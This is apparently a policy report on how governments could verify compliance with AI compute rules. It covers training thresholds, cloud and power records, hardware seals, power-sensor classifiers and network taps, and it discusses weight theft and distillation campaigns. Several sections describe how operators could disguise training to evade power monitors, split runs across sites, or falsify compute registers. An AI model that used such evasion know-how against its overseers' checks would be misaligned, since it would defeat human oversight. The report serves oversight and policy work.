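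The final run uses only part of a developer's compute, however. Developers also need chips for experiments, abandoned runs and serving users, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026 at almost $10 billion. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s costs about $140 million, less than 2 percent of that. A secret project that had to discover its own methods would therefore be much easier to notice than the final run alone, though one that copied published methods would need fewer experiments.

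The United States could respond by lowering its thresholds to 10²⁵ FLOP, but David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says this would burden smaller developers. He puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Judging by Kaplan's disclosure, that gap seems too large, at least for most of Anthropic's models. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million in rent on the same assumption, so a developer that can afford one can probably also afford the paperwork. However, a lower threshold would give the authorities more developers to check.

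Governments could also set thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response but pointed out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. An agency would also find loss harder to check from outside than compute, because it can't measure an unreleased model's loss without the developer's cooperation.

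### Asking the developer and the landlord

Developers' declarations are the easiest evidence to get, and for most of the laws they are nearly the only evidence. A developer knows the size of its training run almost exactly because it has logs of which chips ran and for how long. The AI Office can ask for those logs and compare them with invoices and the model's size. But it must first suspect that the model exists, and outsiders have little reason to suspect this if the developer never releases it.

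Anthropic has offered more than the law requires. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it gives figures on how it allocates its compute and promises independent evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams. Evaluators with that access could confirm a statement like Kaplan's, which outsiders currently have to take on trust. However, a company conducting a secret training run is unlikely to volunteer for this scrutiny.

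If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also has records of who signed the contract, who pays, how many chips the customer reserved and for how long. The provider can also see whether the chips form one tightly connected cluster, which a large training run normally requires. Alvarez & Marsal advises providers to verify customers' identities, log their usage and look for unusual patterns, and treats these steps as export controls as much as ordinary computer administration.

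Bills are particularly useful for ruling out violations. On the assumptions above, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP an hour, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A cautious regulator would assume that the chips ran at their full advertised 16-bit speed, which lowers the figure to 2.8 million. A customer that bought only a million H100-hours therefore could not have crossed the threshold on that provider's chips in 16-bit training. Someone who bought 20 million could have, but might have used them all to answer users' questions.

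Cloud providers usually promise not to read customers' code or data, so they often can't tell whether a customer was training a model or running one for users. They can look for hints in how the chips are used. Chips in a training run tend to stay busy day and night for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls with the time of day. But a company that uses a model to process documents in bulk can keep its chips just as busy.

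The provider may also be wrong about who the customer is. A contract with a Singaporean start-up doesn't necessarily reveal that a company in Hangzhou pays for it and uses the chips, and a customer can rent from several providers, none of which sees the total. BIS proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models, but it did not finish the rule before the Biden administration ended. A shared register of large customers would solve some of these problems, but it would also tell a government who rents computing power from whom. It would not cover a developer that owns its data centre, because that developer does not need to rent from a provider.

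### Looking at the building

A site's electricity connection limits how much computing it can do. A data centre with a 5-megawatt supply could not complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year on H100s, so an agency concerned only with runs of that size could ignore it. For larger sites, meter readings can show whether the site is busy. Power companies already have these readings, although a site with its own generators may not appear in them.

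The readings are much less informative about what the chips are doing. A training run may produce a steady load with brief dips when the chips pause to save their progress, but other jobs can look similar. In a shared building, the utility's meter may also combine the load of a dozen customers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it difficult to classify work from power use when a well-resourced state is trying to hide it. They think classification could be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could run known jobs on the same machines and record their power use.

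Satellite images show the construction of a data centre, its substation and its cooling equipment. Analysts can use these to estimate the site's power demand, often months before it opens, which gives an agency time to ask who the customer will be. Heat from the roof or cooling units may later show that the machines are running. The images won't show which chips are inside or who is logged in to them. A site built to avoid attention is also hard to find in satellite images, since 3,200 chips would fit in part of an existing factory or warehouse with a good electricity supply.

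For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Their framework separates checking that declared work is what the developer says it is from checking that there is no undeclared work, in either known or hidden data centres. Satellites help mostly with hidden data centres and do almost nothing to show whether a known one is doing the work its owner declared.

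### Following the chips and the staff

Chip purchases show who could do a large run. A company that has just received 30,000 H100s might be secretly training at 10²⁶ FLOP, while one that has never bought or rented more than 500 is not. The chip register described earlier would therefore help to detect training runs as well as smuggling. But smuggling makes purchase records a less reliable guide. Epoch AI's central estimate is that there are 660,000 H100-equivalents in China, enough for about twenty simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP if someone could gather them into suitable clusters. Chinese-made chips would add to that, and neither US export licences nor Nvidia's records cover them.

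Purchases are also weak evidence of what a large developer did with its chips. Anthropic or OpenAI could fit a 10²⁶ FLOP training run into its normal operations without buying anything extra.

Staff who prepare the data, write the training code and keep the cluster running know whether they are training a model and roughly how large it is, which an agency cannot tell from buildings and invoices. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work among their six main methods of verification. They note that these could start with relatively little preparation, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

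California's law already protects certain employees who report serious risks, and the AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco or Paris has a fair chance of using them safely. An engineer in Shenzhen who reported an employer to Washington would risk prison, so the better witnesses to Chinese companies' training runs are probably staff at the foreign data centres that rent them the chips. The reward scheme that the Senate has passed might reach those staff, since it would be open to foreigners.

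### Runs spread over many sites

A developer can spread a training run across several sites. During training, the machines regularly exchange updates to the model, which is easiest within a single building, but newer methods let them exchange less data or do so less often. Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to let many data centres act as one, and warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. At the speed assumed here, seven such sites could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Each would draw about 7 megawatts, so a satellite analyst looking for a 45-megawatt building would miss them.

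In an unregulated market, developers have good reason to concentrate their chips because long-distance links are slower and cost money. Scher and Thiergart worry that a ban would change this, because a government that wanted to break it would deliberately spread out its training run. An agency might then have to monitor fairly small data centres, of which there are far more. The rule on linked data centres addresses this problem for a single operator with several sites. It is less clear how BIS would apply the rule to sites with different owners, each of whom sees only part of the work.

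Spreading a run across sites also creates evidence. More sites mean more contracts, electricity bills and technicians, and the sites must exchange data for weeks. Network companies can see the volume and destinations of that traffic, even if encryption hides the contents. The traffic could look much like an ordinary backup, but an agency that already suspected one site could use it to look for the others.

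An agency would most like to know how many chip-hours are unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, lets a verifier check it, and shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. A site with 40,000 H100s has about 86 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the verifier confirms what the chips were doing for 60 percent of them, nearly 35 million are left, enough for about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The site could have used them to complete a training run above the EU's threshold, but not one above California's. To rule out a run above the EU's threshold as well, the verifier would have to account for about 92 percent of the hours.

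The calculation also has to cover every site that might have taken part. Ten data centres, each with a tenth of that many unexplained hours, could together have done the same 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The calculation depends on an accurate register too. An operator could hide a run by recording it as work for ordinary customers, and the agency could not tell from the meter or the invoice that the entry was false.

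## Could hardware show what chips were used for?

An inspector needs evidence from the machines to catch a training run that an operator has registered as ordinary customer work. In 2026 researchers tested some ways of collecting this evidence on real chips, and a clip-on sensor can now distinguish training from other work on a single chip in a laboratory. Nobody has yet shown that any method works across a whole data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

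The inspector must confirm that each job was what the operator declared and that the chips did nothing else. Reading the code, data and model would largely confirm this, but these are the operator's most valuable secrets, and the inspector may work for a rival government. Most designs therefore try to show the inspector whether the operator complied while revealing as little else as possible. In theory, an operator could do this with mathematics alone, using a "zero-knowledge proof" that a computation followed the rules. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by the Washington think tank IFP, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

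Baker and colleagues propose six methods of verifying compliance, which they call layers. Three are technical: features inside the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. But they expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

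### Records made by the chip

Chips already record their work in detail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and data transfers. But engineers designed these counters for finding faults, and the readings pass through software that the operator controls. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job.

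Attestation can show the inspector which software the chip is running, and an inspector who trusts that software has some reason to trust its log. But the inspector also has to trust the company that designed the chip, and a Chinese inspector is unlikely to trust Nvidia when checking an American data centre.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor that both sides can examine. This "guarantee processor" would sit in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, and everything going to or from the chip would pass through it. It could sign reports about the chip's work and, if the parties wanted, block work that broke the rules.

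A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), explains how such processors could count the FLOP behind a model trained on many chips:

1. Each guarantee processor starts its count at zero and adds the operations that its own chip performs.
2. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a list of the counts for every chip that contributed to the data.
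3. The receiving processor merges this list with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip, so that no work counts twice.
4. When the model leaves the cluster, the processor signs the list.

The list for a million chips would be only about 30 megabytes. A developer might try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it as if it were new data. To prevent this, the designers would delay outside data for a few months unless an auditor had vouched for it. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

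A count of operations doesn't show what the operations were for. The designers would eventually like the processors to log every calculation and check the log automatically, but this is much more demanding than counting. They estimate that each chip would add about 10 kilobytes to the log every second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would add about a gigabyte every second.

### Taps on the network

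An inspector can also watch the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints that anyone can compute from data but nobody can turn back into the data. A check would work like this:

1. The tap copies everything that crosses the link and computes hashes of it.
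2. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator loads the data into a sealed audit room, where computers confirm that it matches the hashes and repeat the declared work.
5. Only the verdict leaves the room.

The operator can't alter the data later without detection, because it would no longer match the hashes. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A simple glass splitter sends the operator a copy of whatever the tap sends the inspector, so the operator can check that the tap isn't sending secrets along with the hashes.

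The inspector needs guards and regular inspections to trust that every cable goes through a tap. A tap at the edge of the site makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out unnoticed, but it can't stop the training itself. To observe training directly, the inspector would have to tap the links between the chips, which carry far more data.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making those links part of the control. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the constant updates that a large training run needs. The method would require physical access but no access to code, and they think existing equipment would need only minor changes. It would suit a site that had promised only to serve users, but a developer with permission to train could not work this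 way.

### Reading the power supply

Chips training a large model tend to repeat a cycle about once a second, in which they calculate and then exchange updates. The power they draw rises and falls with this cycle. An inspector can measure the power with a sensor on the cable, and the operator's software can't alter the reading.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier distinguished training, serving users and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways. A classifier that had learned from the other three disguises caught the hardest one only 48 to 88 percent of the time, and caught each of the rest at least 99 percent of the time. An extra rule raised that detection rate for the hardest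 disguise to at least 98 percent, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the rate without the rule is probably a better guide to how well a classifier would catch disguises nobody has anticipated. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor designed to catch cheating without anticipating specific tricks. The inspector first records the chip's supply current while it does its declared work, and the monitor then flags anything that looks different. In a test on one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a very small model and assumed a cheater who did not adapt to the monitor.

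The method depends on good initial recordings. If they leave out a permitted type of work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, but the inspector will at least know something is wrong. An operator who corrupts the recordings can do more harm, because the monitor may then raise no alarm during training. Inspectors can run a known training job to see whether the monitor reacts, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every kind of corruption.

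False alarms could also overwhelm an agency. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, a hall of 3,200 chips would produce nearly 9,000 a day. That rate is unreliable because it comes from a single alarm in one test, but inspectors would clearly have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving oddly at once.

A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter. When the operator did not disguise the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings. The most effective of eight disguises avoided detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the method still detected at least 87 percent of disguised runs over a full day. At the same detection setting, a compliant site would have a false alarm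 about once every 1,000 days.

In small training experiments, a developer using the same disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model. A run that would normally take 32,000 H100s for 90 days would then take about 62,000 to 117,000 for the same period, which would be much harder to buy or rent unnoticed. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data, and other jobs with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. The field has moved quickly, since as recently as April 2026 Ansari could find no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

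Power is a much poorer guide to how much computing took place, because some operations use far less energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100. In the worst case, an inspector could not use a power record to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. When the operator was tightly restricted and the inspector could repeat the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 percent.

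Suppose the 5.9 percent also held for a site with 40,000 H100s. At the advertised 16-bit speed, the site could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could remain hidden, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

### Repeating random parts of a training run

Developers save snapshots of a model during training so they can restart after a fault. An inspector can use these to check a declared run without repeating all of it. The developer hands over a hash of each snapshot, and of the data and code for the segment that follows. The inspector later picks segments at random. For each one, a trusted computer loads the starting snapshot, repeats the training and compares the result with the next snapshot. Researchers call this evidence a proof of training or proof of learning.

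If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of segments are false, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one of them. The same formula applies to network records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding misreporting of 0.1 percent.

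The number of checks stays the same however long the run is, but each check takes more computation when the segments are longer. With hourly snapshots, a 90-day run has 2,160 segments, and repeating 300 of them means redoing 14 percent of the training. With a snapshot every five minutes, the share falls to 1.2 percent. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, repeating that share would still take 1,000 H100s about a month, and the developer would have to store nearly 26,000 snapshots, each several terabytes in size for the largest models.

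An agency could often make fewer checks. Falsifying 1 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run frees only 10²⁴ FLOP for something else. To hide a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer would have to falsify about 10 percent of the segments, and 30 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

This catches false entries in the register but not work that the operator left out, so the inspector still needs power sensors, taps or a full account of the chips' time. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting data and code designed by a cheat to pass partial re-runs is an unsolved problem.

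Re-running a computation might not reproduce the original hash, even if the operator is honest. AI chips round their results at every step, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recomputing parts of a fine-tuning job in a protected area of a processor and accepting small numerical differences. However, this tolerance also gives dishonest operators some room to hide changes.

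Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that much of this disagreement is avoidable. Except with a few compressed models, standard software for running models gave identical results when the type of chip, the software and the number of simultaneous requests were the same. Cankaya also built an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and exactly reproduces the output of several Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100. An inspector could then treat any mismatch as a failed check. The emulator covers running models rather than training them, and its full test used a model with 4 billion weights. Repeating part of a very large training run on a smaller cluster would be harder, because dividing the work differently changes the rounding.

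### Seals, guards and spare memory

All these methods fail if someone can open a server or bypass a tap unnoticed. In the guarantee-processor design, the enclosure would respond to tampering by erasing the secret key the chip uses to sign its reports. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. That would deter thieves, but a false trigger would ruin an expensive chip, and technicians have to open servers for repairs.

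*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concedes that engineers can prove much less about a physical barrier than about software. Ansari therefore recommends aiming to detect tampering rather than prevent it completely, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals. This seems realistic, though some nuclear seals have reportedly been compromised.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes supplementing seals with cameras, sensors, random inspections and perhaps guards. Cankaya argues that a state cheating in secret would have to evade every check every time, because the inspector needs to catch it only once.

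Inspectors could also check that a machine has no room for hidden work. They would fill its memory with random data and then request random pieces of it. A machine that had kept space for a secret model could not return the correct data. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun testing this on H200 chips. The company's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a wipe would take about 24 hours for a server with the newer GB200, or 43 minutes if the disks were skipped. One full wipe a month would take up about 3 percent of the machine's time.

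| Method | What it observes | What the inspector has to trust | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own records | Operations, memory use, software | The chip's design and firmware | Counters and attestation exist; tamper-resistant metering is a proposal |
| Network taps | Data entering and leaving a site or group of chips | The taps, cabling and guards | Ordinary taps are on sale; the version for rival states is a design |
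| Power sensors | Current or power drawn | The sensor and the initial recordings | Tests on single chips; simulations of whole sites |
| Repeated segments | Declared training | The computer that repeats the work | Exact repetition works for running small models; large training runs are untested |
| Sealed servers | Attempts to open or alter a server | The seal, and the people guarding it | Seals exist for other uses; the self-erasing AI enclosure is a proposal |

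### How long would it take to build?

Estimates of the time needed range from months to most of a decade, mainly because some designs attach equipment to existing chips and others require new chips. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration of their network device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Cankaya's targets for a complete system of taps and audit rooms are installation within weeks or months and a cost below 10 percent, ideally below 1 percent, of that of the hardware it monitors. Several of the system's parts do not exist yet.

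*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that developing a working guarantee processor, enclosure and checking software would cost $10 million to $100 million. Its estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. Deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts fit existing servers easily; otherwise it would have to wait for new chips. Money is a minor obstacle, since $100 million buys only about 4,000 AI chips at $25,000 each.

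Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari surveyed 20 mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty are also the least mature. By the time they were ready, chip production might no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments could require to install them.

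A lack of serious attempts to break the prototypes may delay adoption as much as the engineering does. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds a system and another attacks it. The system has to detect when someone moves the chips without permission, and use an H100's power draw to estimate how much computing it does, to within 10 percent on standard benchmarks. The A100 results suggest the error would be much larger if an operator chose jobs to mislead the meter.

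Governments that need verification sooner could send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, if the inspected country agrees to them.

### Chips outside the system

Attaching equipment to existing servers works for chips already sold only if inspectors know where the chips are. The proposals for guarantee processors include the caveat that a state could keep a large stockpile of older chips without these processors, or secretly make new chips without them. Smuggled chips present the same problem.

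Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split enforcing an agreement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips from going elsewhere, and finding hidden sites. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to monitored sites. These are also the easiest to control, because an inspector who can't tell what the chips are doing can insist on switching them off. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require chips to be switched off in such cases.

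Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden sites to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. They cite Epoch AI, which located the data centres holding about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, and a training run at the EU's threshold needs less than half that power.

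Like Scher and Thiergart, they would therefore track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. This is plausible as long as three companies make nearly all the specialised memory and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Countries would declare their existing chips when they joined, so inspectors would have to search only for undeclared ones. But if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous training run, even a modest undeclared stockpile could be enough for one.

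### Who would be in charge?

Someone could use verification equipment to steal a model. Cankaya proposes putting the audit room inside the operator's building, with at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each set would check the same evidence, and a verdict could leave the room only if all of them agreed. The equipment might fill only three server racks, which would make the room fairly practical to guard.

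If the computers disagree, the cause could be cheating, a software bug or a random memory error. Inspectors would soon destroy the agreement if they treated every mismatch as a violation, but they would deter nobody if they accepted every excuse. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance how an investigation would escalate and how much more the operator would have to disclose at each stage.

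The choice of who inspects is mainly political. The draft treaty would let a technical body choose the verification methods and an executive council disable chips remotely. Few governments would readily let foreigners shut down their data centres. The guarantee processor's designers would require several parties to approve any change to the rules, so that no single country could impose one. Baker and colleagues want similar safeguards for enforcement and warn that verification could concentrate information and power.

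Most of these proposals assume a treaty between rival states, which does not exist. They would help less with the current American controls, because a power sensor can't reveal whether a customer's parent company is in China. They could be more useful for policing the exemption for recommender systems, although the published tests have concentrated on language models. BIS could try this by making sensors a licence condition for a few large data centres abroad. The operators would have to agree to let an inspector install the sensors and investigate alarms, and BIS would have to decide whether the inspector should work for the US government, the host country or an independent auditor.

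## Could an agency detect a model being stolen, copied or sent abroad?

A power sensor may show that chips are training a model, but not where the finished model goes. An agency would usually learn that someone had copied a model only if the model's owner noticed and reported it. According to Ansari, compute is easier to govern than trained models because an agency can detect the large sites that training needs, restrict who gets the chips, and measure the amount of computation. None of these methods works well on a trained model, because it is a file.

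### A terabyte in 13 minutes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit line, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries it in:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

The original model still works after it is copied, and the copy can cross a border without customs officers seeing it. Running the copy for a small group of users takes few chips. A single server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the model. A thief who wanted to serve millions of people would need thousands of chips, which might attract attention.

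Because the file is large, a company can slow a theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days, which leaves time to detect it and respond. But only the company can set that limit and monitor the traffic.

### The export control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a new classification for model weights, 4E091. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS also claimed authority over some weights produced abroad with American technology. It advised US cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign when a foreign company's American subsidiary pays to train an advanced model and then receives the weights. This check was sensible because the cloud company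 can see both the customer and the file.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", and Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 repeal also removed 4E091, the rule's control on model weights. There is therefore no record of whether the agency could have caught violators. It would probably have relied on honest companies applying for licences. The training-compute threshold would also have excluded most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, judging by Kaplan's disclosure about the compute used to train them.

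The control did not apply to published weights, and it is hard to see how any control could. Once a developer posts a model online, people in any country can download it, and nobody can recall the copies. Published models also limit what a control on closed models can protect. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, and several Chinese developers publish their weights. Someone who stole a year-old American model might therefore gain little beyond what they could already download.

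Prosecutors can still use other laws to charge a person who steals trade secrets or breaks into a computer, and the president can impose sanctions on foreigners for serious trade-secret theft. But these laws punish people after the fact, and they do not require a company to tell anyone before it sends its own model to its own data centre in Malaysia. With 4E091 gone, BIS would generally have no application or shipment to inspect.

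### Eighteen days in June 2026

The Commerce Department briefly controlled two finished models in another way. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Mythos or Fable, the company's most capable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone.

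Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls were gone. The broadcaster DW reported that the company had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

In this case, officials also reportedly acted on a private tip, from another American company that told them researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Compliance was unusually easy to check because anyone with an account could see that the models were off. If Anthropic had blocked only foreigners, officials would have needed evidence of each user's nationality, which only Anthropic could have provided.

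The legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had said in three advisory opinions that remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using rules on military-intelligence users to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. The episode shows that the US government can shut down a model quickly, but the approach is poorly suited to routine enforcement because American customers lost access too.

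### Theft by outsiders

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels that have become the usual standard for protecting weights. Each level is based on the attackers that a company could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and many insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought reaching level 5 would take years and need help from national security agencies.

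Some developers have made commitments along these lines. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends higher RAND security levels for more capable models. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights, but said it was not aiming to stop state attackers who specifically targeted the company. In February 2026, it revised its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. California now requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of protection. Outsiders therefore mostly rely on the companies' own accounts of how good their protection is.

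The best-known leaks were easy to detect because the people responsible published the files. Meta gave researchers restricted access to its first Llama model in 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model, and the French company confirmed the leak after users noticed that the model resembled its own. A foreign intelligence service that stole weights would have strong reason to keep them private, and the company might not find the intrusion in its logs until months later, if at all.

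Of the three, theft is probably the one an agency has the best chance of noticing before the company does. American intelligence agencies watch foreign hacking groups, and may see stolen files on a server abroad or hear people discussing them. But such discoveries depend more on luck than on inspection, and the agency might be unable to use the evidence in court.

A duty to report would be more dependable. The EU's code of practice asks the developers that signed it to report serious security breaches, including the copying of weights, within five days. California's law requires companies to report the theft of weights to the state's emergency office only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a company's best model without triggering that duty.

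### Linwei Ding's uploads

Insiders are harder to stop because they already have permission to open the files. The main prosecution so far is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer who took documents about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking a model.

Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Ding moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the indictment, Google noticed a further upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that the files were a record of past work, and signed a statement that they were gone. Late that month, the company learned that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Google then searched the network records and found the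 earlier uploads, 19 months after the first.

An alarm for large transfers would not have helped, because two thousand pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, and even with diagrams they would be a tiny fraction of a terabyte. The FBI could hardly have found the uploads without Google, since both the files and the logs were on Google's computers. An agency that followed Chinese start-ups might have noticed the pitch in Beijing, but the pitch would only have been evidence of a second job, which is not a federal crime.

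Agents arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). Prosecutors later added charges. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*).

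In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven of Ding's espionage convictions, because the evidence could not show beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The judge found "no indication at trial" that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He upheld the theft convictions, each of which carried up to ten years in prison (The Standard, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

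Prosecutors could prove the copying from Google's logs, but they could not prove whom it was for. An agency investigating stolen weights would have the same difficulty if the thief had founded a company and had no visible link to a government.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so it does not require access to the weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies in China that allegedly use false accounts to collect answers from American models. Anthropic, for one, does not sell its models in China.

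Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the first detailed accusation in February, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. OpenAI and Google also complained of Chinese distillation that month.

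In June Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had run a larger campaign, involving more than 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September the company was accusing seven Chinese developers (Anthropic, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). It gave totals for five of them, but the periods differed in length, so the table adds a daily average.

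| Developer | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

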